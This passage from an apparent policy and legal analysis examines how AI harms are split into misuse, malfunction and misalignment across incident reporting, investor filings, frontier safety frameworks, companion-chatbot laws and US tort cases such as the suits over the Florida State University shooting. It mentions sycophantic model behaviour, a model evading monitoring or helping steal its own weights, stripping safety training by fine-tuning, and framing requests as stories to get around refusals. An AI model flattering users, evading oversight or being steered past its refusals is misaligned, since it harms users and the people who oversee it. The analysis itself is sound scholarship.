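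EU rules require banks to combine computer failures that share a cause, and banks commonly investigate fraud when losses rise above a set level. Gomez and colleagues propose treating standing AI harms similarly, so that an unusual rise in the rate of harm would trigger a report. This could work for mental-health emergencies if companies measured them the same way, which they currently do not. With a threshold based on past rates, the existing level of harm also counts as normal, which could benefit a company whose product was harmful from the start.

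*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a simpler expansion, extending Article 73 to every type of incident and sorting the reports with a shared classification. This would cover more small harms, but somebody would still have to notice each one. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be compulsory because the companies best placed to notice harms have the least reason to report them.

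### What companies tell investors

Even a compulsory report may never reach the public. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and promise only annual summaries without names. Reports under the EU AI Act go to the authorities. Securities filings, by contrast, are public. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, which are the risks a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They may be liable for misleading statements.

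*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings had covered the kinds of harm that companies' AI systems later caused. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and identified the companies that had provided or deployed each system. They used two Claude models to sort the incidents into the 24 types of risk in the AI risk repository. In a check on 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's. The researchers then labelled the passages about AI in 18,229 filings from 328 companies in the same way.

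For each incident, they checked whether its type of risk appeared in the company's filings when the incident began, and again in the company's next quarterly or annual filing. They could do this for 1,901 incidents. In 950 of them, about half, the type of risk appeared at neither point.

In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already mentioned "harmful content" from AI in its filings, so the researchers counted the first type of risk as disclosed. They found no mention in the filings of harm to the supply of reliable news.

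The test was lenient toward companies, counting Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" as disclosure when Bing Chat invented facts. In a sample of 94 matches, the researchers' main coding model classified 43 as relying on similarly general statements and five more as using passages that did not describe the harm.

| Type of harm | Type of risk never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures | 33% |
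| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 42% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 97% |
| Damage to the information ecosystem | 100% |
| Concentration of power | 95% |

The last three rows make up what the researchers call social system harms. Companies never disclosed the type of risk in 165 of these 169 incidents, or 98%. That figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It fell to 58% when they used the repository's seven broad domains instead of its 24 types, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to public information. The equivalent figure for system failures stayed at 33%, so the gap was much smaller but did not disappear.

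Disclosure has improved for some harms. In 2016–19, 61% of system failures were of a type that companies never disclosed, compared with 19% in 2024–26. Most of the new disclosure came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many companies added the same risks to their disclosures at about the same time, so they were probably responding more to general concern about AI than to their own failures. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 individual incidents.

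### Why some harms stay out of the filings

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each harm affects the company. A crash can lead to a recall, and people who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy can complain, sue or stop buying from the company. Disinformation harms the public, so individuals rarely have a claim against the company. In 365 of the 951 incidents whose type of risk appeared at some point, the relevant passages named only the company as a victim, through losses such as fines or damage to its reputation.

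Fraud can cost other people money even when the company's technology works perfectly. In most of the fraud incidents, a user or another outsider had misused the system, for example to run scam advertisements with faked celebrities on Facebook. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the victim usually bears the loss. Companies disclosed this type of risk less often than system failures, but they were more likely than usual to add it after an incident, which the researchers attribute to growing pressure.

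The division into misuse and accident would explain the results less well. The AI risk repository classes both fraud and large-scale disinformation as misuse, yet companies never disclosed the type of risk involved in 42% of fraud incidents and 97% of disinformation incidents. Cyberattacks and weapons, also classed as misuse, were among the risks companies disclosed most often. The system failures category mixes attacks on AI systems with errors by those systems.

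The cost explanation also has weaknesses. The researchers had data on what companies disclosed but not on what each incident cost them. Company size may explain some of the missing disclosures, because a harm that would ruin a small firm can be immaterial to a very large one. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, although some incidents injured its own workers. The sample also excludes privately held companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

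Misuse makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could match to company filings. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records named no company that had provided or deployed the AI. Someone defrauded with a cloned voice, for example, may never find out whose software the swindler used, in which case the researchers cannot include that company's filings in the comparison.

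The researchers' coding instructions include a separate label that could test the division more directly. For each incident, the coding model recorded whether the harm came from using a system for its intended purpose or from misuse, and whether the person misusing it was the deployer, a user or an outsider. The published results contain no breakdown by this label, but the data are public, so someone else could use it to check whether companies disclose misuse less often than other harms. They could not use it to separate malfunctions from harm caused by systems working as intended, because "intended purpose" covers both a chatbot that makes an error and a companion app that isolates its users as planned.

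## How the split decides which safeguards are required

Before releasing a new model, a company has to decide which dangers to test it for and which results would delay the release. The largest AI developers publish these decisions in documents called frontier safety frameworks. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to have a framework and comply with it, so a company's own list of risks can gain legal force. Under the law, the framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, and a company may leave all other risks to its terms of use.

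### From a category to a safeguard

If a developer fears that a beginner could use its model to make a biological weapon, it classes the danger as misuse, because the danger comes from a person who means harm. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how researchers then write a threat model, a realistic account of who the attacker might be, what the model would contribute and how much damage would follow. The researchers use it to derive a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the model would make severe harm much easier than existing tools do. Testers cannot ethically ask a beginner to build the weapon, so they rely on substitutes, such as exam questions about laboratory methods.

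If the model scores well below the threshold, the developer can argue that it cannot cause the harm and needs no special safeguards. Otherwise the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious ones, restricts access or guards the weights against theft. A separate team then tries to defeat these measures. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of how the measures work, to make up for the far greater effort a real attacker may put in. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

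Most of the work is in making the threshold precise. If the threshold is the point where a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm, somebody has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. Shah and colleagues say this takes an enormous amount of threat modelling. Nobody does this work for a harm that has no category, so the harm has no threshold and there is no agreed response to a worrying test result.

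OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties specific duties to three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High if it could help people with basic technical training create known biological threats, and OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

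Crossing a threshold can delay work and raise computing costs. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company isolated work on the model much more strictly and paused many training and evaluation jobs until they met the new standard. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. An incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also prompted some of these measures. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

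In April 2025, ten days after publishing the framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had told the company beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the model did well in formal tests and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI later acknowledged that none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Most people would call this a malfunction, so it fitted under a broad heading, but OpenAI had no specific test for it and no rule about what to do if the model failed one.

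### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues name four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but develop technical measures only for the first two. They also limit the paper to severe harm, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, because they argue that preparation for such harm can't wait until it occurs.

Whether a harmful output is misalignment or a mistake depends on its cause. A model that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned, since the cause is in the model or its training. A model that jokes about death to someone who happens to be at a funeral has made a mistake, because nothing in its input indicated where the person was.

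Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out because ordinary safety engineering already handles them fairly well. Besides testing and releasing systems in stages, developers can keep AI away from decisions with extreme stakes and add a "shield" that checks each action before it takes effect. Similar practices have made severe harm from human error very rare. That is a good reason for researchers to focus on other risks, but it should reassure the public less, because the practices protect people only where companies follow them. When Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, it had nobody whose sole job was to assess safety. Shah and colleagues also concede that competing powers might deploy military AI despite the risk of a disastrous mistake. Preventing that would require addressing the competition, which is a structural risk that the paper also leaves out.

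A single developer's limited power is only one of the paper's reasons for leaving out structural risks. Each risk tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, and people disagree politically about what a solution would be. The causes also act slowly, which in principle leaves plenty of time to counteract them.

These reasons hold for much of their list. No AI company can settle how democracies should cope with misinformation or prevent dictators from using AI for surveillance. But the list also includes social companions that distract people from real relationships, and a company that makes companions could do a lot about that by changing its product. The argument that slow harms leave time for a response also holds only if somebody measures those harms along the way.

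A companion app tuned to prolong conversations fits none of the four areas well. Its users mean no harm, so their dependence on it isn't misuse. The behaviour comes from the app's training, so it isn't a mistake, but the developer chose that training, so it is hard to call the app misaligned with the developer's intent. The remaining area, structural risk, by definition covers harms that changing one system would not have prevented, but changing this app would have helped at least some of its users. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive.

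The paper classifies sycophancy as misalignment, citing an experiment in which a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. Flattery can make people more dependent on a model, so research on misalignment may reduce part of the harm. But this classification covers flattery only when it results from training that went wrong. If a company deliberately trains a model to flatter people because flattered customers stay longer, the same behaviour is no longer misalignment, and the technical programme no longer clearly covers it.

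### Why developers need two sets of safeguards

The split is sound engineering for the dangers that do come from hostile users or disobedient models. Filters and vetting do little against a model with the wrong aims, because it can do damage while carrying out an innocent request from an approved customer. Shah and colleagues want such a model to be supervised so that overseers learn about any side effects the model itself has information about.

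Giving a model good aims does not prevent someone from stealing it. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that safety training has a rather shallow effect and that people who hold a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards by training it further. A stolen model could therefore become dangerous even if it behaved perfectly for its developer, so the developer has to protect the weights.

OpenAI's cybersecurity category shows why a company might need both kinds of safeguard. At the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external release, since some customers may be criminals. For large-scale internal use, it requires safeguards against misalignment, because even when the only users are its own staff, a model skilled at hacking could get past the monitoring the company relies on to control every other risk. A single requirement for "adequate safeguards" might easily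 have led engineers to guard against criminal customers and overlook the risk from the model inside the company.

Some measures guard against both misuse and misalignment. Monitoring can catch a criminal or a misbehaving model, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, deals with both risks together when it discusses external release. Shah and colleagues also imagine a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help steal its weights. They would combine both sets of safeguards against it, which is easy enough when a company has already built them. It is much less clear which set would apply to a well-behaved AI companion whose user is contented but increasingly isolated.

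### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought it back

Persuasion was once among the risks that could hold up an OpenAI release. OpenAI listed it beside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy in the first version of its framework, a beta from December 2023. In 2024 the company tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness by comparing its political articles and conversations to articles by professional writers. It rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three risks.

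In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns persuasion to the Model Spec, which describes how the model should behave, and to two measures aimed at users: restrictions on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to delay a release.

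The new criteria for tracked categories suggest a reason. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Political persuasion probably does not clearly meet the last criterion, because opinions change gradually and can change back, although an election decided by manipulation would be hard to undo. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revised framework's clearer categories and its emphasis on newer threats such as autonomous replication, while others had concerns about the changes.

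Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025 and told Axios that it had developed tests with human participants, according to *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The definition covers models that "could be misused" to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, so the current *Frontier Safety Framework* places manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. That wording fits a propagandist using a persuasive model better than it fits a developer changing people's behaviour through its own model.

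In May 2026 OpenAI brought persuasion back, under the name "harmful manipulation", in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The document sets out capability tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and estimates the severity and probability of harm from each. It does neither for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said the Preparedness Framework, which still has no category for persuasion, remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks. In August it promised to develop the Preparedness Framework further, mainly to bring monitoring, alignment and security together.

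OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing before release. This is quite persuasive for propaganda, since a campaign may show up only as a pattern across many accounts. Monitoring could in principle also detect emotional dependence, which takes weeks or months to develop. But a team looking for coordinated propaganda has no particular reason to notice one lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night.

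### The EU's list of risks

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assuming it would apply to five to 15 companies. Developers who sign must identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce those that are not. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks they must always assess: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

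The code does not sort these risks by whether anyone meant harm. Its entry on weapons covers "attacks or accidents", and its list of possible causes includes malicious users, unreliable models and the number of people using them. It also defines manipulation more broadly than Google DeepMind does, mentioning the strategic distortion of behaviour in large populations, particularly through long exchanges in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. A lawyer could try to apply that definition to a chatbot trained to keep millions of people talking. The developer would answer that the definition refers to "enabling" such distortion, which suggests a campaign by someone else.

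| Risk | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Misuse | Tracked, with safeguards against misuse | Tiers | Always assessed |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | Tracked, with safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Tiers | Always assessed |
| A model escaping human control | Under machine-learning research and misalignment | Partly tracked as self-improvement, otherwise mostly research categories | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Always assessed |
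| Manipulation | Misuse | Left to the Model Spec, usage restrictions and investigations | Listed, without tiers | Always assessed |
| Emotional dependence | No heading of its own | No category | No category of its own | Possible under public mental health |

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it covers two broad types of risk: (1) misuse and (2) machine-learning research and misalignment. Google DeepMind (2025) added a note to its announcement of the previous version, explaining that 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" in some domains alongside the existing critical capability levels.

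### Whether anyone must measure emotional dependence

OpenAI noticed the possibility of dependence early. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, it described testers whose language suggested a bond with the model, and said the longer-term effects needed study. This observation appeared in a discussion of societal effects, outside the risk ratings, so it had no bearing on whether the model counted as safe to release under the framework. Even the persuasion category, which still existed then, would hardly have helped, because its tests measured whether GPT-4o changed people's political opinions.

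Under the 2025 criteria, dependence would have trouble qualifying as a tracked category because it develops gradually, many people could recover from it, and thousands of deaths would be hard to trace to it. It can still be measured. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. That is an improvement on 2024, but the testing is voluntary, and OpenAI could change the test or the passing score without changing any of its framework's thresholds.

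The EU code comes closer to imposing a duty. Besides the four risks that developers must always assess, they have to look for others, and the code lists public mental health among the examples to consider. A developer that concluded dependence was a systemic risk would have to go through the whole process, including testing the model and deciding what level of risk is acceptable. It could also fairly easily conclude the opposite, because a systemic risk under the code must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a much older model can keep a lonely person talking. A developer might argue that better memory and more natural speech make attachment stronger, but nothing forces it to take that view.

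The code also applies only to model developers, not to companies that build products on their models. In the invented case, it wouldn't cover the wellness company, which decided not to cap conversation length. The developer that licensed the model to the company might have to consider public mental health, but would have no direct say over whether to cap conversations.

Laws on companion chatbots do cover such products. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. It applies regardless of the model's size or whether a harm began with misuse or malfunction. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they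 must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

From July 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of crisis referrals. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. These requirements don't cover measuring dependence, and the Raine case showed the limits of counting referrals. An earlier draft of the bill addressed engagement more directly by requiring operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing use, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

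New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. It also requires them to remind users, adults as well, that the companion is not human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. These reminders may help someone who has lost track of time. They will probably do less for people who already know that the companion is a machine, like the long-term users Eom and colleagues interviewed, who continued even when they recognised a risk.

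In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of human-like chat services to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become, and to intervene when someone showed signs of addiction. A company can do this only by analysing the emotional content of private conversations. It would also learn which customers find it hardest to leave, information that is as useful for selling subscriptions as for protecting people.

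## How liability rules treat misuse, malfunction and intended operation

A company may build a safeguard that no law requires if it expects to pay for the harm the safeguard would prevent. In the United States, that expectation comes mostly from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. American courts consider a user's misuse, but the outcome usually depends on whether the company should have expected that misuse.

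### Misuse and intervening acts in American courts

A user's misuse can help a company show that its product was not defective, but in many states a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, including those from misuse. A chair maker should expect people to stand on chairs. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a federal appeals court held Ford liable after a drunk driver crashed a Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles an hour, on tyres not designed for speeds above 85. Ford had marketed the car for its performance, so it should have expected some buyers to speed, and it had not warned them adequately about the tyres.

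Misuse can also break the chain of causation, if the user's act was unexpected enough for a court to treat it as the real cause of the injury. But an act does not break the chain when the likelihood of that very act is what made the defendant careless. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, applies this rule even to crimes. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a man who had been drinking heavily, and he shot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. The Florida Supreme Court allowed her claim for negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person who is likely to hurt others with it. (Older decisions often treated suicide as breaking the chain, which may matter in Raine v. OpenAI.)

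Finally, a jury can reduce a user's compensation according to her share of the fault. If a Florida jury put 30% of the fault on the woman in the wellness case, she would lose 30% of her compensation. At 51% she would get nothing, under a rule the state adopted in 2023. A stranger whom the user injured would not lose compensation this way, because the stranger did nothing wrong.

Foreseeability matters because it separates the risks a careful company would have guarded against from those it could not have known about. But whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends, as it did with Dobbe's malfunctions, on how broadly one describes it. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court used a broad description for duty and a narrower one for causation. A defendant owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a general zone of foreseeable risk. To be liable, it must also have foreseeably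 and substantially caused the specific injury, though it need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events. The wellness company would struggle to contest either point, particularly because telling a chatbot that a request is for a story is one of the best-known ways around a refusal.

Congress has overridden this analysis for the gun industry, but not for AI developers. A 2005 law bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of their products, with an exception for negligent entrustment.

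### New York's test for an intervening human actor

New York's legislature tried to write a similar analysis into the RAISE Act. In the text as passed, which AGORA reproduces, harm by an "intervening human actor" counted as the result of a developer's activities only if it met all of these conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
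- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

Under this test, a criminal's bad intentions would not have excused the developer, but the developer would not have been liable for everything criminals did. A strict reading of "probable consequence" would have excused developers from most misuse, because a poisoning is not the probable result of releasing a chatbot, even if the developer can foresee that somebody will attempt one. On a looser reading, the phrase adds little to ordinary foreseeability.

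The March 2026 amendment deleted the test before a court could choose between these readings. The act now covers foreseeable risks to which a frontier model will "materially contribute", so weaker versions of the first two conditions survive, but whether the developer could have prevented the harm is no longer part of the definition. The deletion did not take away a claim from victims, because the original act gave them no right to sue under it. Only the state's attorney general could have used the test, and only for harms on a catastrophic scale. The conditions are still a good guide to what a court would consider in a smaller case.

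### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales and wounded several others. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student, who pleaded not guilty. Ikner had more than 16,000 interactions with ChatGPT over about 18 months, according to court records described in FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Her claims against OpenAI in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* include negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment (News4JAX, 2026). Negligent entrustment is the claim that succeeded against K-Mart.

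The most factual part of the dispute is whether ChatGPT contributed to the killings. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say it advised Ikner on where and when he would find the most potential victims and which gun and ammunition to use. In the passage quoted by CyberScoop, Joshi's lawyers call the product's unsafe condition a substantial factor. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri answered that ChatGPT had given factual responses that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. If Ikner would have quickly found the same facts with a search engine, ChatGPT made little difference. This argument is stronger for general facts about guns than for advice that applied them to a particular campus and time of day.

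Another suit over the shooting, *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (July 2026), goes further and claims that the attack would have been impossible without ChatGPT. That will be very hard to prove, since people have carried out mass shootings without a chatbot. It is also more than the law usually requires, because a substantial factor in causing harm does not have to be indispensable.

Foreseeability depends on whether one considers all of ChatGPT's users or only Ikner. Joshi says that OpenAI "knew this would happen", and with hundreds of millions of users the company could certainly expect a few to plan violence. That supports a general duty to take precautions, but it does not show that anyone could have identified Ikner as one of those few. Her lawyers argue that his questions, taken together, gave reason to fear an attack and even pointed to his own university.

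Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) objects that each of these topics has innocent explanations. Most people who think about suicide never shoot anyone, plenty of people read about assassination attempts, and a student who asks what would follow a campus shooting may simply be afraid of one. The article also doubts that ChatGPT remembered the earlier conversations during the later ones, although OpenAI could in principle have reviewed an account's history either way. The objection about innocent explanations is convincing for those questions, but much less so for a question about when a building would hold the most victims, if Ikner asked it in anything like those words.

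According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT flattered Ikner, reinforced his beliefs and never flagged the exchanges for a person to review. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool and says it works continuously to detect harmful intent and "limit misuse", according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. The company also gave police information after it identified an account it believed to be Ikner's. This does not show that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, because finding an account is far easier once the police have a suspect.

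### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The argument about warnings has some support in existing law. Americans generally have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, but a Florida appeals court refused to follow that ruling in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). OpenAI can reasonably argue that if Florida would not impose this duty on a psychiatrist, it should not impose one on a software company.

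But Joshi also complains about the answers ChatGPT gave. A bystander who overhears a threat and stays silent differs from a shop assistant who answers the customer's questions and sells him the rifle. OpenAI will probably win if the judge sees the case as one about silence. But if the judge sees it as one about assistance, the absence of a duty to warn does not settle it, and the main issue becomes whether the harm was foreseeable.

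Free speech is another obstacle for the widow, who has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended criminals to use the book, but OpenAI has made no similar concession.

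A more recent ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, helps her somewhat. The 2025 case, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot. The judge declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let the product claims continue over defects in the app, but not over ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and another federal court in Florida does not have to follow the ruling. The distinction between defects and ideas also makes Joshi's claims hard to classify, because a failure to flag dangerous conversations looks like a design defect, but advice about a gun looks more like an idea.

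Joshi's lawyers also prepared for a defence under Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information supplied by somebody else. Law360's summaries of the motion and her reply do not mention this defence. It would be fairly weak, because ChatGPT composes its own answers. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT builds them from other people's writing and the user's prompt, but most journalists also work from material supplied by others and are still considered the authors of their articles.

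The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026, so the case has not yet established any law about misuse of a chatbot.

### Other suits over users' crimes

More people hurt at Florida State have since sued. Like the plaintiff in the *Mall* suit, the plaintiff in *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* also named Sam Altman as a defendant. Another survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

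In November, James Gates of North Carolina sued over his estranged wife's alleged attempt to poison him. The suit lists nine causes of action against OpenAI and Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). Gates alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions about him and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it, as Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes. If the chats bear this out, foreseeability will be a much smaller problem for Gates than for Joshi, because the plan would show that the danger was visible in the conversation. OpenAI also could not easily argue that the information was available elsewhere, because the plan would be specific to Gates.

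After a man killed his mother and himself, both estates sued over his use of ChatGPT, hers in state court and then his in federal court. Kang (2026), in *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*, reports that OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the son's case because it largely repeats the mother's. However, a jury could reduce the compensation for the son's estate because of his own fault, whereas the mother was his victim.

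The Florida Attorney General's complaint accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT, in violation of a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It mentions mass shooters, but its central claim concerns what OpenAI told its customers, so a gunman's later crime is less of an obstacle to the suit. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the attorney general also wants a new law with heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots are involved in crimes.

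### What a developer does under each rule

A liability rule can change whether a developer pays for a safeguard. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a user will do $10 million of harm to strangers with a developer's chatbot. A safeguard costing $200,000 would cut the chance to 1%. The user could pay only $50,000 in damages.

Without the safeguard, the expected harm is 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. With it, the expected harm is $100,000. The safeguard therefore prevents $400,000 of expected harm for half that price, and is worth having. Whether a developer that cares only about its own costs will buy it depends on the rule. (The user's $50,000 would lower the developer's expected bill by at most $2,500, so the table ignores it.)

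| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user is liable | $0 | $200,000 | Skips it |
| Negligence | $500,000 | $200,000 | Buys it |
| Recklessness, if the developer never measured the risk | $0 | $200,000 | Skips it |
| Recklessness, if it knew the risk and ignored it | $500,000 | $200,000 | Buys it |
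| Strict liability | $500,000 | $300,000 | Buys it |

If a user with $50,000 causes $10 million of damage to strangers and only he is liable, the strangers are left with $9.95 million of losses. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter such a user, because he can't lose more than he has.

Under negligence, a court can compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents, a method Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. By that standard, a careful developer would buy the safeguard. It would then owe nothing if the remaining 1% risk led to harm, and the strangers would again bear nearly all the loss.

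This result assumes courts get the facts right and make the developer pay in full. If the developer thinks a careless company has less than a 40% chance of losing in court, its expected bill falls below $200,000 and it skips the safeguard. The same happens if each defendant pays only its own share and juries usually assign more than 60% of the fault to the user. Juries that habitually blame users could therefore lead a developer to skip a safeguard that the rule nominally requires.

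Florida has partly ruled out that possibility. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), about a shooting in a store's car park, the state's Supreme Court held that negligent businesses could not reduce their share of liability by having the jury assign fault to the gunman. A later law changed this for some claims against property owners. If the rule applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI could not reduce its share in the Joshi case by having the jury assign fault to Ikner, though it could still argue that he was the only cause.

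A recklessness standard gives developers a reason not to look for risks, because a company that tests its chatbot, finds a 5% risk and launches without an affordable safeguard has created evidence against itself. Under this standard, the wellness company's managers would have been less exposed to liability if they had never read the test results.

Strict liability makes the developer pay for the last 1% as well. That compensates the victims and gives the developer a reason to take precautions nobody else knows about. If an engineer finds another fix that costs $30,000 and halves the remaining risk, the developer saves $50,000 in expected liability by using it. A negligence court might never learn that the fix existed. What American courts call strict product liability is often milder, because a plaintiff who challenges a design usually has to prove that a better one was available.

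### A safe harbour for user misuse

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to join and met the body's heightened standard of care would in return be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse. It would remain subject to other laws, including those on civil rights and consumer protection.

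Ball argues that AI changes too quickly for a single government regulator, and that researchers understand the systems too poorly for anyone to get the rules right on the first attempt. Several private bodies could try different standards and compete on cost and methods of checking. Ball also doubts that tort law alone can govern the transition to advanced AI. He does not think policing users is enough either, because only the developer can take steps such as making a model resist manipulation or monitoring it for illicit requests.

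The trade would suit a developer that values predictability, because it could learn what the standard required before anyone was hurt. In the numerical example, a certifier that required the $200,000 safeguard would get the right result without a trial, but one that didn't would put the developer in the table's top row, where only the user pays. Competition between certifiers could lower standards, since their customers are the companies they judge. Ball recognises this risk and includes measures against it.

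Under the proposal, a great deal of money would also depend on whether an event counted as misuse. If a user tricked a chatbot into bypassing its safeguards, a certified developer would want to call the event misuse, and the victim would want it treated as a malfunction. The wellness company's argument from its terms of service could decide the case, unless the statute defined misuse as requiring an intention to harm.

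California senators considered a similar scheme in 2025, SB 813, but did not pass it.

### The Illinois bills

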